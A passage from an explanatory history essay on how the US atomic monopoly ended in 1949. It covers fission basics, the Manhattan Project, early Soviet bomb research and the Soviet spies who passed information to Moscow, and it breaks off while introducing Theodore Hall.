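# How the US atomic monopoly ended in 1949 and how much Soviet espionage hastened it

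## What an atomic bomb requires and how the United States built the first

An atomic bomb draws its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States tested the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American atomic monopoly is the period of about 49 months between the two tests, when no other country had built an atomic bomb.

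The American atomic monopoly ended sooner than official American forecasts had suggested. It later emerged that several people inside the American and British projects had been passing secrets to Moscow. Historians and officials have argued since 1950 about how much time this spying saved the Soviet Union, meaning how much later the first Soviet test would have come without espionage. Any estimate depends on what a country needs to build a bomb and how much of that a spy can supply.

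### Fission, the chain reaction and critical mass

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and uranium has 92. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 238 protons and neutrons in total, and about 0.7 per cent is the slightly lighter uranium-235. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, which made them hard to separate and accounts for much of the cost of the first bombs.

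In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a far lighter element. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. The physicist Nagamiya (2026) writes in *The Atomic Bomb* that one fission releases nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning a molecule of paper.

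Fission also frees neutrons, about 2.5 on average when uranium-235 splits. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, an idea the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had in 1933, before anyone knew of fission. The reaction's course depends on how many neutrons from each fission, on average, cause another. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly one, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor. If it is above one, the reaction grows exponentially. When each fission causes two more, for example, the number of fissions per generation passes 10<sup>20</sup> after 67 doublings. A useful explosion requires more than 20 orders of magnitude between the first fission and the last, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), a study of the bomb's lessons for developers of artificial intelligence and other new technologies.

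Neutrons also escape through the surface of the material. A small lump loses too many to keep a reaction going, while a larger one loses a smaller share because it has less surface for its volume. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction is called the critical mass. It depends on the material's shape, purity and density, and on what surrounds it.

A bomb must also work with fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, and reactors exploit this, but a chain reaction in slow neutrons would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, so a bomb needs fissile material, which here means uranium-235 or the artificial isotope plutonium-239.

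The basic physics was public before the war began. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about the chain reaction, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined. Ord recounts that the group published in *Nature* in March and April 1939, that the *New York Times* carried an article on fission explosions on 29 April, and that German officials held a secret meeting on the subject the same day.

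### Two routes to fissile material

One route is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium. Chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes, so a plant has to sort them by their small difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps drive a uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each pass achieves very little, so the plant repeats the step many times. In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply into a separate collector. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, one laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect a single gram of uranium-235 this way. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb therefore required industrial-scale plants.

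The other route is to make a new element, plutonium. Uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium at Berkeley in February 1941 and showed by May that it was more likely to fission than uranium-235. A production reactor supplies the neutrons. It holds natural uranium inside a moderator, a material such as very pure graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons. Some neutrons keep the chain reaction going in the uranium-235, and others convert uranium-238 into plutonium. Operators then remove the uranium, leave it for some weeks while the worst of its radioactivity decays, dissolve it, and extract the plutonium.

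Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so a chemical plant can separate them, although its staff have to work by remote control behind thick concrete. Chemical separation made plutonium the cheaper material. Ord estimates that the American uranium bomb cost about three times as much to develop as the plutonium bomb, and that the uranium effort produced fewer weapons.

### Gun and implosion bombs

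Until it is used, a bomb must keep its fissile material in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction, then change it very quickly to one that can. If stray neutrons start the reaction too early, the material pushes itself apart and most of the energy is never released.

A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another along a barrel. It was easy to design compared with the rest of the work, and the United States used one at Hiroshima without testing the type first. The designers initially planned a gun for plutonium as well. But measurements in 1944 showed that plutonium from a reactor contained some plutonium-240, an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously. Those neutrons would start the chain reaction before a gun could bring the pieces fully together, so the project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

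That left implosion, in which explosives surrounding the plutonium compress it until it can sustain a chain reaction. The pressure has to arrive almost evenly from every side, and nobody had done anything like it. According to Gosling, the implosion weapon seemed unlikely to work in the summer of 1944. The laboratory reorganised itself around the problem and had a working device a year later. The American test of July 1945 and the Soviet test of August 1949 both used implosion bombs.

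### The Manhattan Project

The American effort began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee, which first spent money in February 1940, when it paid out $6,000.

Much of the push for something larger came from Britain. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazism then working in Birmingham, argued in March 1940 that an aircraft could carry enough nearly pure uranium-235 to make a bomb. The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that the British government convened to check the idea, agreed in July 1941 and thought a weapon possible in about two years. An American review that May had still discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons. Britain was under bombardment and short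 of money and could not build the plants itself, so it accepted American leadership and sent scientists to join the work. The British group at the bomb laboratory included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was already a Soviet agent.

In 1942 the US Army's Corps of Engineers took charge of the bomb project, through an office with the cover name Manhattan Engineer District. General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Nobody knew which process would work, so Groves paid for several at once and largely skipped the pilot plants that normally come between a laboratory and a factory. The work was expensive and often chaotic. Magnets for the electromagnetic plant needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead, and rust and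 sediment in the cooling oil then shorted out the first set. The gaseous diffusion plant was well under construction before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier for it. No enrichment process was good enough alone, so the managers ran three in combination.

Most of the work took place at three sites. The table's populations come from the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, and its cost shares come from Ord.

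| Site | Work | Population, 1945 | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment; a pilot reactor | about 75,000 | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington | Production reactors; chemical separation of plutonium | 15,000 (in nearby Richland) | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design and assembly, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer | 6,000 | 4% |

The remainder went on other research, materials, overheads and the aircraft.

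Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field. It ran at half a watt. The first Hanford reactor started up in the early hours of 27 September 1944, lost power after about three hours, and stopped altogether the next evening. Xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, had insisted on extra fuel tubes over the objections of some scientists who thought this overcautious. The operators used those tubes to overcome the effect. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945 and tested the implosion bomb on 16 July.

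On 6 August 1945, President Harry Truman announced that the atomic bomb project had employed 125,000 workers at the peak of construction and cost two billion dollars (*Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, Teaching American History). In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) used the project's personnel records to put the peak at 125,310, in June 1944. He estimates that, because of high turnover, about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945, or one American in every 250.

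Estimates of the bomb project's cost depend on the end date used. Gosling gives about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but the project's monthly accounts, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article, show spending reaching that total only in December 1946. Ord counts spending up to August 1945, includes the cost of preparing the bombers, and gets $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of American war spending.

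### What a rival would need

A second country needed three things: the knowledge that a bomb works, design information, and fissile material together with the industry to make it.

Before 1945, knowing that an atomic bomb could be built was very valuable. A government considering a bomb project could not tell whether it would cost millions or billions, or take years or decades, and it would lose whatever it had spent if it gave up before succeeding. Ord calls feasibility "a single bit of information" and compares the government's position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. The bombing of Hiroshima showed publicly that a bomb was feasible, so nobody needed a spy to learn that afterward.

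Design information is knowledge of how to build a bomb or a plant, and it is compact enough to carry in a briefcase. It includes drawings of the weapon, but someone who knew the American project's results would also know that a plutonium gun fails, that xenon can stop a large reactor, and which enrichment methods had progressed beyond the laboratory. Errors on such points could seriously hinder a project. German physicists rejected graphite as a moderator because they had mismeasured it. They never discovered the mistake, and so came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. However, a stolen design also includes its owner's misjudgements. The Americans dropped the centrifuge as an enrichment method in November 1942, yet after the war small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made it work far more efficiently than anything at Oak Ridge.

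Fissile material was the part that no courier could deliver in useful amounts. Producing it required tons of uranium, reactors or enrichment plants, chemical works, electric power and a very large workforce.

Truman made much the same distinction at a news conference on 8 October 1945, according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945). He told reporters that the science was already known worldwide and that the American secret was the know-how to apply it. He thought even that know-how would be of little use to other countries without the industrial plant and engineering ability to use it. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe went further, arguing that there was no essential secret to steal and that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years, as Time's *Science* column reported.

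The budget seems to support them. Los Alamos, where the design secrets were, took 4 per cent of the money, and a spy there could copy only the results of that spending. But money is a poor measure of difficulty here. Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire and very scarce, so the budget understates the difficulty of the steps that required insight. Information could also save industrial effort, because stolen findings could let a government build one kind of factory instead of four.

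The time each country took to build a bomb also doesn't show how much espionage helped. The United States tested a bomb 34 months after Groves's appointment, with no earlier bomb to copy. The Soviet Union took four years from the order of 20 August 1945 that made its project a top priority, and on those figures alone it might have managed without spies. But the Americans had undamaged industry, ample uranium and many of Europe's refugee physicists, while the Soviet Union was recovering from invasion and short of uranium. How much the spying mattered therefore depends on how far Soviet physicists had got by themselves and on what was holding them back.

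## Soviet bomb research before Hiroshima, 1939 to mid-1945

Soviet physicists began studying fission within months of its discovery, and in 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet government did not order work on a bomb until September 1942, and the project remained small until August 1945.

### Fission research up to June 1941

Most of the leading scientists in the later bomb project came from Leningrad. Abram Ioffe, who directed the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, opened a nuclear physics department there in December 1932, when the subject seemed to have no practical use. Igor Kurchatov took charge of the department the next year, at age 30. The city's Radium Institute had the first cyclotron in Europe, a machine that accelerates particles to fire at nuclei. A third Leningrad institute, under Nikolai Semenov, studied chemical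 chain reactions. Two of its members, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, therefore already knew the mathematics of chain reactions when news of fission arrived.

In 1939 and 1940 Khariton and Zeldovich published calculations of what would keep a chain reaction going in uranium. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many for natural uranium to sustain the reaction. Sustaining it required either slightly enriched uranium or a moderator that absorbs fewer neutrons, such as heavy water or carbon. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study for the US Air Force Academy based on Russian publications, the two also gave a seminar in the summer of 1939 on the conditions for a nuclear explosion.

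In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. They repeated the measurement in a Moscow metro station to check that cosmic rays were not the cause. Spontaneous fission later ruled out the American design for a gun-type plutonium bomb.

The estimate of 10 kilograms comes from a paper that Zeldovich and Khariton wrote in 1941 but never published, because Germany invaded that June. The historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes it in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Zeldovich and Khariton started from a paper on critical mass that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain. Peierls and Otto Frisch also drew on that paper for their secret memorandum of March 1940. The MAUD Committee's report of July 1941 gave a figure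 of 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. Soviet physicists could thus work out from published British research, without espionage, that a bomb might be small.

In Britain that finding led to a decision to build a bomb, but Soviet scientists got a weaker response. In July 1940 Vladimir Vernadsky, Alexander Fersman and Vitaly Khlopin, senior members of the Academy of Sciences, wrote to the deputy premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that Britain, the United States and Germany were working feverishly on uranium. They asked for work on isotope separation, a more powerful cyclotron and a state reserve of uranium. Soviet researchers had learned of the foreign work from a 1940 *New York Times* article, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's book. The Academy formed a Uranium Committee under Khlopin, which approved a research plan for 1941. But most physicists still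 thought that practical use of atomic energy was 15 to 20 years away.

### The Kharkov proposal

A few physicists were more impatient. On 17 October 1940, V. Maslov and V. Shpinel of the Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute in Kharkov sent the defence commissariat, or ministry, a description of a uranium bomb and proposed that the Soviet Union start making such weapons in secret (*Claim for an Invention from V. Maslov and V. Shpinel*, 1940). With their colleague Fritz Lange, a German émigré, they also proposed enriching uranium in a centrifuge, which spins a gas so fast that the heavier isotope gathers towards the wall.

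Maslov then appealed directly to the defence commissar, Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941). He argued that the pure science was advanced enough to begin practical work, and asked for a special uranium laboratory where physicists could work alongside engineers, chemists and military specialists. He also promised aircraft with almost unlimited range, and wrote that a cubic metre of uranium oxide could release as much energy as the Dnieper dam produced in 25 years.

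The expert reviews of Maslov and Shpinel's bomb proposal were discouraging. In his review of 17 April 1941, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Conclusion of Radium Institute of Academy of Sciences on Invention*, Khlopin thought the proposal had no real basis and contained a good deal of fantasy. Maslov and Shpinel had written that the radioactive products of fission would make good poisons because they had no smell. Khlopin replied that in harmful quantities they would produce ozone, which anyone could smell. If a chain reaction ever worked, he would rather use it to drive engines. He was more favourable to the centrifuges, which the Uranium Committee wanted to test as models. Shukhovitsky, in *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*, also rejected the bomb proposal as impractical.

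Many years later, Khariton, the chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, examined the Kharkov design and concluded that it had nothing to do with a real atomic bomb. His conclusion undercuts the Wilson Center archive's description of Maslov and Shpinel as the first Soviet scientists to reveal how to make a nuclear weapon. Their work on centrifuges was more useful, and the government returned to it in 1942.

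Khlopin also raised the problem of uranium supply. He put world production at 250 to 275 tons a year, while the Soviet plan for 1941 was about half a ton of uranium salts. That amount of salts contains less than 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Even with perfect separation, a year's output would have supplied at most about a third of what Zeldovich and Khariton thought a bomb needed, and nobody in the country could yet separate the isotopes in quantity. These figures count against the claim by Andranik Petrosyants, a senior official in the Soviet project, that only the German invasion stopped the Soviet Union from having nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Shamberg also rejects the claim and attributes it to patriotism.

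### The MAUD report reaches Moscow

The invasion stopped most of this research. The institutes moved east to Kazan and other cities, many scientists joined the army, and others turned to urgent military problems. Kurchatov left nuclear physics to help protect ships against magnetic mines.

By October 1941, Soviet agents in London had sent Moscow the main conclusions of the MAUD Committee, including that British scientists considered a bomb feasible. Accounts differ on which agent was the source. Holloway names John Cairncross, and says the report reached Moscow that October through Anatoly Gorsky, the head of the Soviet intelligence station in London. Shamberg, following a Russian book on the intelligence files, credits the diplomat Donald Maclean, code-named "Homer", with a message of September 1941. The message described a meeting on 16 September, chaired by Lord Hankey, at which British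 officials heard that a bomb was possible within two years. Cairncross and Maclean both belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet agents in the British establishment. Cairncross seems the likelier source, because he was Hankey's private secretary at the time.

The report led to no action for months. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in two or three years could not help stop it. Holloway says that Lavrenti Beria, who headed the secret police and foreign intelligence, also thought the Cambridge agents' material was too good to be true. According to an intelligence officer whose letter Carnegie Quarterly quotes, Beria suspected that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge resources on work with no future. Stalin dismissed the first reports for much the same reason and doubted that so destructive a bomb was possible.

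The suspicion was less absurd than it now looks, since the reports contradicted the prevailing assumption that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb Geographies*). The military emergency can't explain the whole delay, because Beria's doubts outlasted it. At a conference in 1996, Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence at the London station and helped to obtain the MAUD report, still called Beria "suspicious and ignorant" (Reed and Kramish, *Trinity at Dubna*, 1996).

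### Flerov's letter and the orders of 1942 and 1943

Flerov reached the same conclusion as the spies after noticing in scientific journals that American, British and German physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that their governments had made the subject secret in order to build weapons. He wrote to leading physicists, the Academy and government officials, and got almost no response. In mid-1942 he wrote to Stalin and warned of disaster if other countries developed the bomb first. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence, had also noticed that publication had stopped and told his officers abroad to look for uranium research. The secrecy that protected American results thus also made it easier to guess that a project existed.

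Shamberg concludes that Flerov's letter did not decide the matter. It added to growing evidence from other sources. Agents in Switzerland had reported German work under Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg. In March 1942 Beria's commissariat prepared a letter to Stalin on the British research, recommending that someone coordinate Soviet work. That spring Ioffe and Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's representative for science, proposed a research centre for nuclear weapons. Holloway gives weight to information about German work that reached Stalin by a route separate from Beria's, and says that Ioffe drafted the order Stalin approved on 28 September 1942. A further report on uranium from Beria to Stalin dates from 6 October, after the decision.

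The order came from the State Defence Committee, Stalin's small war cabinet, and called for a feasibility study. *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gave the Academy until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Meanwhile, the Academy's institutes were to separate a little uranium-235 using centrifuges and thermal diffusion, which relies on the isotopes' slightly different movement between hot and cold surfaces.

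When officials reviewed progress the following February, almost everything was late, according to the *Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR* (1943) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

| Task | Deadline | Position in February 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear laboratory | none given | Running in Kazan under Kurchatov |
| Thermal-diffusion apparatus | 1 January | Design only; completion expected at the end of February |
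| Enough uranium-235 for physical research | 1 March | Not yet begun |
| Study of fission in uranium-235 | 1 April | Waiting for the uranium-235 |
| Design of Lange's centrifuge | 20 October | Reached the factory in mid-December |
| Working laboratory centrifuge | 1 January | Not expected before March |
| Materials and two lathes | 1 November | None supplied, because the Academy had not sent in the specifications |

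On 11 February 1943 the State Defence Committee issued a second order, which strengthened the project and led to the laboratory's move to Moscow. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, took overall charge, and Beria was to supply the intelligence. The deputy premier Mikhail Pervukhin and Kaftanov handled daily business. By several accounts Stalin wanted Ioffe as scientific director, but Ioffe pleaded his age and recommended Kurchatov, then 40 and not yet a full member of the Academy. According to Holloway, Kurchatov wondered whether the work could help in the war at all and whether he was the right person to lead it. The Academy formally established his institute, Laboratory No. 2, on 12 April 1943.

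### Kurchatov's reviews of the intelligence

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in October or November 1942, about a year after the MAUD report reached Moscow. He reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the British document was clearly the work of very good physicists. In March 1943 he sent Pervukhin two longer reviews.

In the first, dated 7 March, Kurchatov considered whether the material might have been planted. He lacked the equipment to check many of its figures by experiment, but judged it genuine. He told Pervukhin that it allowed his laboratory to bypass "very labor-intensive phases" of the work, in the translation printed in Carnegie Quarterly. Some of it only confirmed what he already knew. British physicists had also observed spontaneous fission, and they proposed to set off a bomb by driving two pieces of uranium-235 together,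 much as Flerov had suggested.

The intelligence changed Kurchatov's plans for enrichment. Soviet researchers had favoured the centrifuge and were surprised that the British preferred gaseous diffusion. Kurchatov added diffusion to the programme. In August 1945 he and Isaak Kikoin, his deputy for isotope separation, wrote a report, quoted in Kutateladze's *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008), that lists four methods of producing fissile material known from abroad: graphite reactors, heavy-water reactors, gaseous diffusion and magnetic separation. They thought they had enough data on the first three to start designing plants. The list omits the centrifuge, which had been the main hope in 1942. The intelligence drew the Soviet project away from a promising idea of its own, although Allied engineers had put much more work into diffusion.

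The material also revived interest in heavy water. Soviet calculations had suggested that a chain reaction in natural uranium and heavy water would not sustain itself, and nobody in the country had enough heavy water to test this. Experiments in Britain by the French physicists Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski suggested that the reaction would sustain itself.

The most important change concerned plutonium, the subject of Kurchatov's memorandum of 22 March. He had noticed brief remarks in the intelligence that something produced in a uranium reactor might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. He went back to articles American physicists had published in *Physical Review* in 1940 on the elements that form when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. The physicists had not yet settled on the names neptunium and plutonium, and Kurchatov called the second element eka-osmium. If it split as readily as he expected,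 the Soviet Union could make a bomb without separating isotopes. He asked for intelligence on what the Americans had learned about it.

At the 1996 conference, Reed and Kramish heard one speaker date the arrival of detailed intelligence on plutonium to 22 March 1943 and another date it to June. The memorandum supports the later date, because it shows that Kurchatov was still working from hints on 22 March. It also shows how a little secret information could make public information more valuable, since the remarks from Britain gave Kurchatov a reason to look again at American articles that had been available in Moscow in 1940. He made building a natural-uranium reactor his laboratory's main task. But his staff had no plutonium to measure, so they learned of its problem with spontaneous fission only from Klaus Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos.

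Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff where such ideas came from. With Pervukhin's permission, he showed papers to a few deputies, each in a particular field. With the others, he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let them run the tests. Some of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

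After the Soviet archives opened, Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *Soviet scientists speak out*, wholly rejected the argument that Soviet scientists deserve little credit for the first bomb, pointing to the research done before 1941. Khariton was defending his own work, but Holloway, who had no such stake, also thinks that Soviet physicists could use the intelligence because they were already so advanced. Kurchatov's reviews of the intelligence in March 1943 support this view, since he could assess a critical mass or a method of detonation because his colleagues had worked on the same questions. But their prewar work had not led them to plutonium, which was used in the first Soviet bomb.

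### A laboratory of 74 people

Kurchatov's laboratory was short of staff, equipment and uranium, which limited its use of foreign intelligence. In their report of August 1945, Kurchatov and Kikoin admitted that for its first year or more the laboratory had been able to do little except analyse secret foreign material, check it by calculation and carry out a few experiments.

The Soviet project was short of both physicists and uranium. Kurchatov (1943), in *Note of I.Kurchatov for M. Pervukhin*, asked the army to release Veniamin Kelman, a junior lieutenant stationed in Uzbekistan who had worked with Lange before the war. Lange's centrifuge was one of the project's main tasks, but he had no assistants. The army kept Kelman until December 1945. In November 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered uranium mining to begin, with a target of 4 tons of uranium salts a year from a mine in Tajikistan,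 but the country still had only about 5 tonnes of uranium on hand in 1945.

Laboratory No. 2 moved into its permanent buildings on the edge of Moscow in April 1944. According to Shamberg, it had 74 employees at the end of that month: 25 scientists, 6 engineers and technicians, 12 workers and 31 support staff. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 two months later.

Kurchatov knew roughly how far the Soviet project lagged behind work abroad. On 29 September 1944 he wrote to Beria that the concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad was unprecedented in the history of science (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). The Soviet effort had improved, he wrote, but it was still "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took the project over from Molotov at the end of the year, and it began to move faster. Design of a production reactor started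 in the spring of 1945, and a decree of 15 May provided for more uranium mining and processing and for the completion of a metallurgical institute in Moscow.

Soviet plans were still modest in 1945. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the whole project employed about 1,000 people or fewer early that year, similar to estimates for the German project. In May, two months before Los Alamos tested a bomb, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more people at Laboratory No. 2, including support staff. Stalin, Beria and Molotov had plenty of intelligence about the American project by then, but they saw no reason to hurry their own until after Hiroshima.

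## What the spies in the Allied bomb projects passed to Moscow

Soviet intelligence had at least four sources at Los Alamos, and others in laboratories and design offices elsewhere in the Allied bomb effort. The sources worked for two rival services, the GRU (military intelligence) and the state security service, usually called by its later name, the KGB. The services told each other little. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian recounts that the KGB spent years trying to recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the American project, and could not understand why such an ardent communist kept refusing. The GRU had already recruited him and told him to turn away anyone else.

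The evidence is much better for some spies than for others.

| Spy | Post | Soviet service | Main evidence of spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, New York and Los Alamos | GRU, then KGB | Decrypted cables; confession |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | KGB | Decrypted cables; KGB files |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | KGB | Confession; decrypted cables; KGB files |
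| Allan Nunn May | Physicist, Montreal | GRU | A defector's documents; confession |
| George Koval | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Ohio | GRU | Fragments that emerged decades later |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | KGB, perhaps GRU earlier | An FBI informant; KGB files |

### What the records can establish

Decrypted cables are the strongest evidence that a person spied, because Soviet officers wrote them at the time and did not expect outsiders to read them. American codebreakers in the Venona project read part of the wartime traffic between Moscow and its intelligence stations, and the US government published the results in 1995. But the cables used cover names, some of which nobody has matched to a person, and a cable is a poor guide to the contents of a long technical report sent separately.

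Confessions give more detail and are the main source on motive, but the people who made them had a good deal to lose. Haynes thinks Fuchs played down his later spying in England, perhaps hoping for a lighter sentence. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress, mentions the opposite worry. Some officials wanted to keep Fuchs's technical confession secret in case he had claimed to have passed on secrets that he hadn't, so that newspapers would print them and Moscow could read them.

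Much of the Soviet side comes from Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist who copied and summarised KGB files by hand between 1993 and 1996. His notes, available in English in *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007), show what officers in Moscow knew and wanted. The notes are his own selection and cover only the KGB, and very little GRU material has become public.

Evidence in the KGB files can also clear people of spying. In January 1943 Moscow told an officer in the United States that its "neighbours" (the GRU) had been cultivating Robert Oppenheimer since June 1942 and that recruiting him did not seem possible. Harvey Klehr, who studied the notebooks with Haynes, told the Emory Report that the case against Oppenheimer as a spy was closed.

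Later claims by intelligence officers are the least trustworthy. KGB memoirs of the early 1990s described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, and some writers searched for him for years. Klehr and Haynes (2019) conclude in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that he never existed. They believe Soviet or Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

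### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. He took doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh, and in 1941 Rudolf Peierls recruited him to work in Birmingham on the theory of uranium enrichment and the bomb. Once Fuchs learned the purpose of the work, he contacted Soviet intelligence through a Communist Party member. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to Soviet intelligence to 1942.

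His motive was political. He told his interrogators that he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He accepted small sums for expenses, but the Joint Committee does not think money mattered to him. It treats such payments as a standard Soviet technique for compromising an agent.

Fuchs at first reported to the GRU. His contacts in Britain included Ursula Kuczynski, another German communist, according to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a GRU summary from January 1944 that lists theoretical calculations on fission and on making a uranium bomb, and records that Moscow valued them highly.

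Fuchs reached the United States in December 1943 with the British mission and worked in New York on gaseous diffusion. He was one of three Britons with complete access to this work at Columbia University. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) reports, from a form that Fuchs filled in himself, that he also advised Kellex, which designed the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and developed the theory of the plant's control system. After the war the United States enriched uranium almost exclusively by gaseous diffusion, the method Fuchs knew best.

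The GRU handed Fuchs over to the KGB when he crossed the Atlantic. His new courier was Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had carried industrial secrets for the Soviet Union since 1935. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) finds that Gold had little interest in money or ideology and worked mainly for his handlers' approval. The GRU had arranged for Fuchs to carry a tennis ball and a book to their first meeting, and for Gold to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers complained that they could hardly imagine a more conspicuous signal, but the two men met without trouble in February 1944.

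In August Fuchs moved to Los Alamos and stopped appearing at his meetings with Gold, who had missed some himself because he was overworked. Nobody in the KGB knew where Fuchs had gone. He and Gold met again early in 1945, when Fuchs visited his sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

By then Fuchs had far more to tell. He worked on implosion in the theoretical division, and as a member of the scientific staff he could attend meetings that brought the divisions together. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, called him one of its most valuable men and said that he "knew everything we did". In June 1945 Gold travelled to New Mexico to collect papers from him. They met there again in September, when Fuchs reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium and described ideas for better bombs, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, an online history. The production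 figures allowed Moscow to estimate how many bombs the United States could make.

In October 1945 Beria received a detailed description of the plutonium implosion bomb. Fuchs was probably its most important source, but Hall and Greenglass had also sent material on the bomb by then, so the description cannot be credited to him alone.

Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's main atomic research centre. He went on supplying information, including some on the hydrogen bomb. In November 1947 he visited Washington as a British delegate to a conference on which wartime atomic information the three allies could publish. In his confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he described growing doubts at Harwell. He began to hold some material back, though he could not say exactly when, and made his last delivery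 in February or March 1949. He had at first meant only to tell Moscow that a bomb project existed, and he thought the worst thing he had done was to explain the principle of the plutonium bomb's design.

The evidence is stronger for Fuchs than for any other atomic spy. A 1944 cable led American investigators to him, and he then confessed in detail. On the Soviet side, Khariton confirmed that the material had arrived and was useful. He wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs, and suggested giving him a medal. Khariton's tribute is more convincing because he otherwise insisted on the achievements of Soviet scientists.

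### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and became the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he worked on experiments for the implosion bomb. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he set out to offer his help to Soviet intelligence and had some difficulty finding anyone who would accept it.

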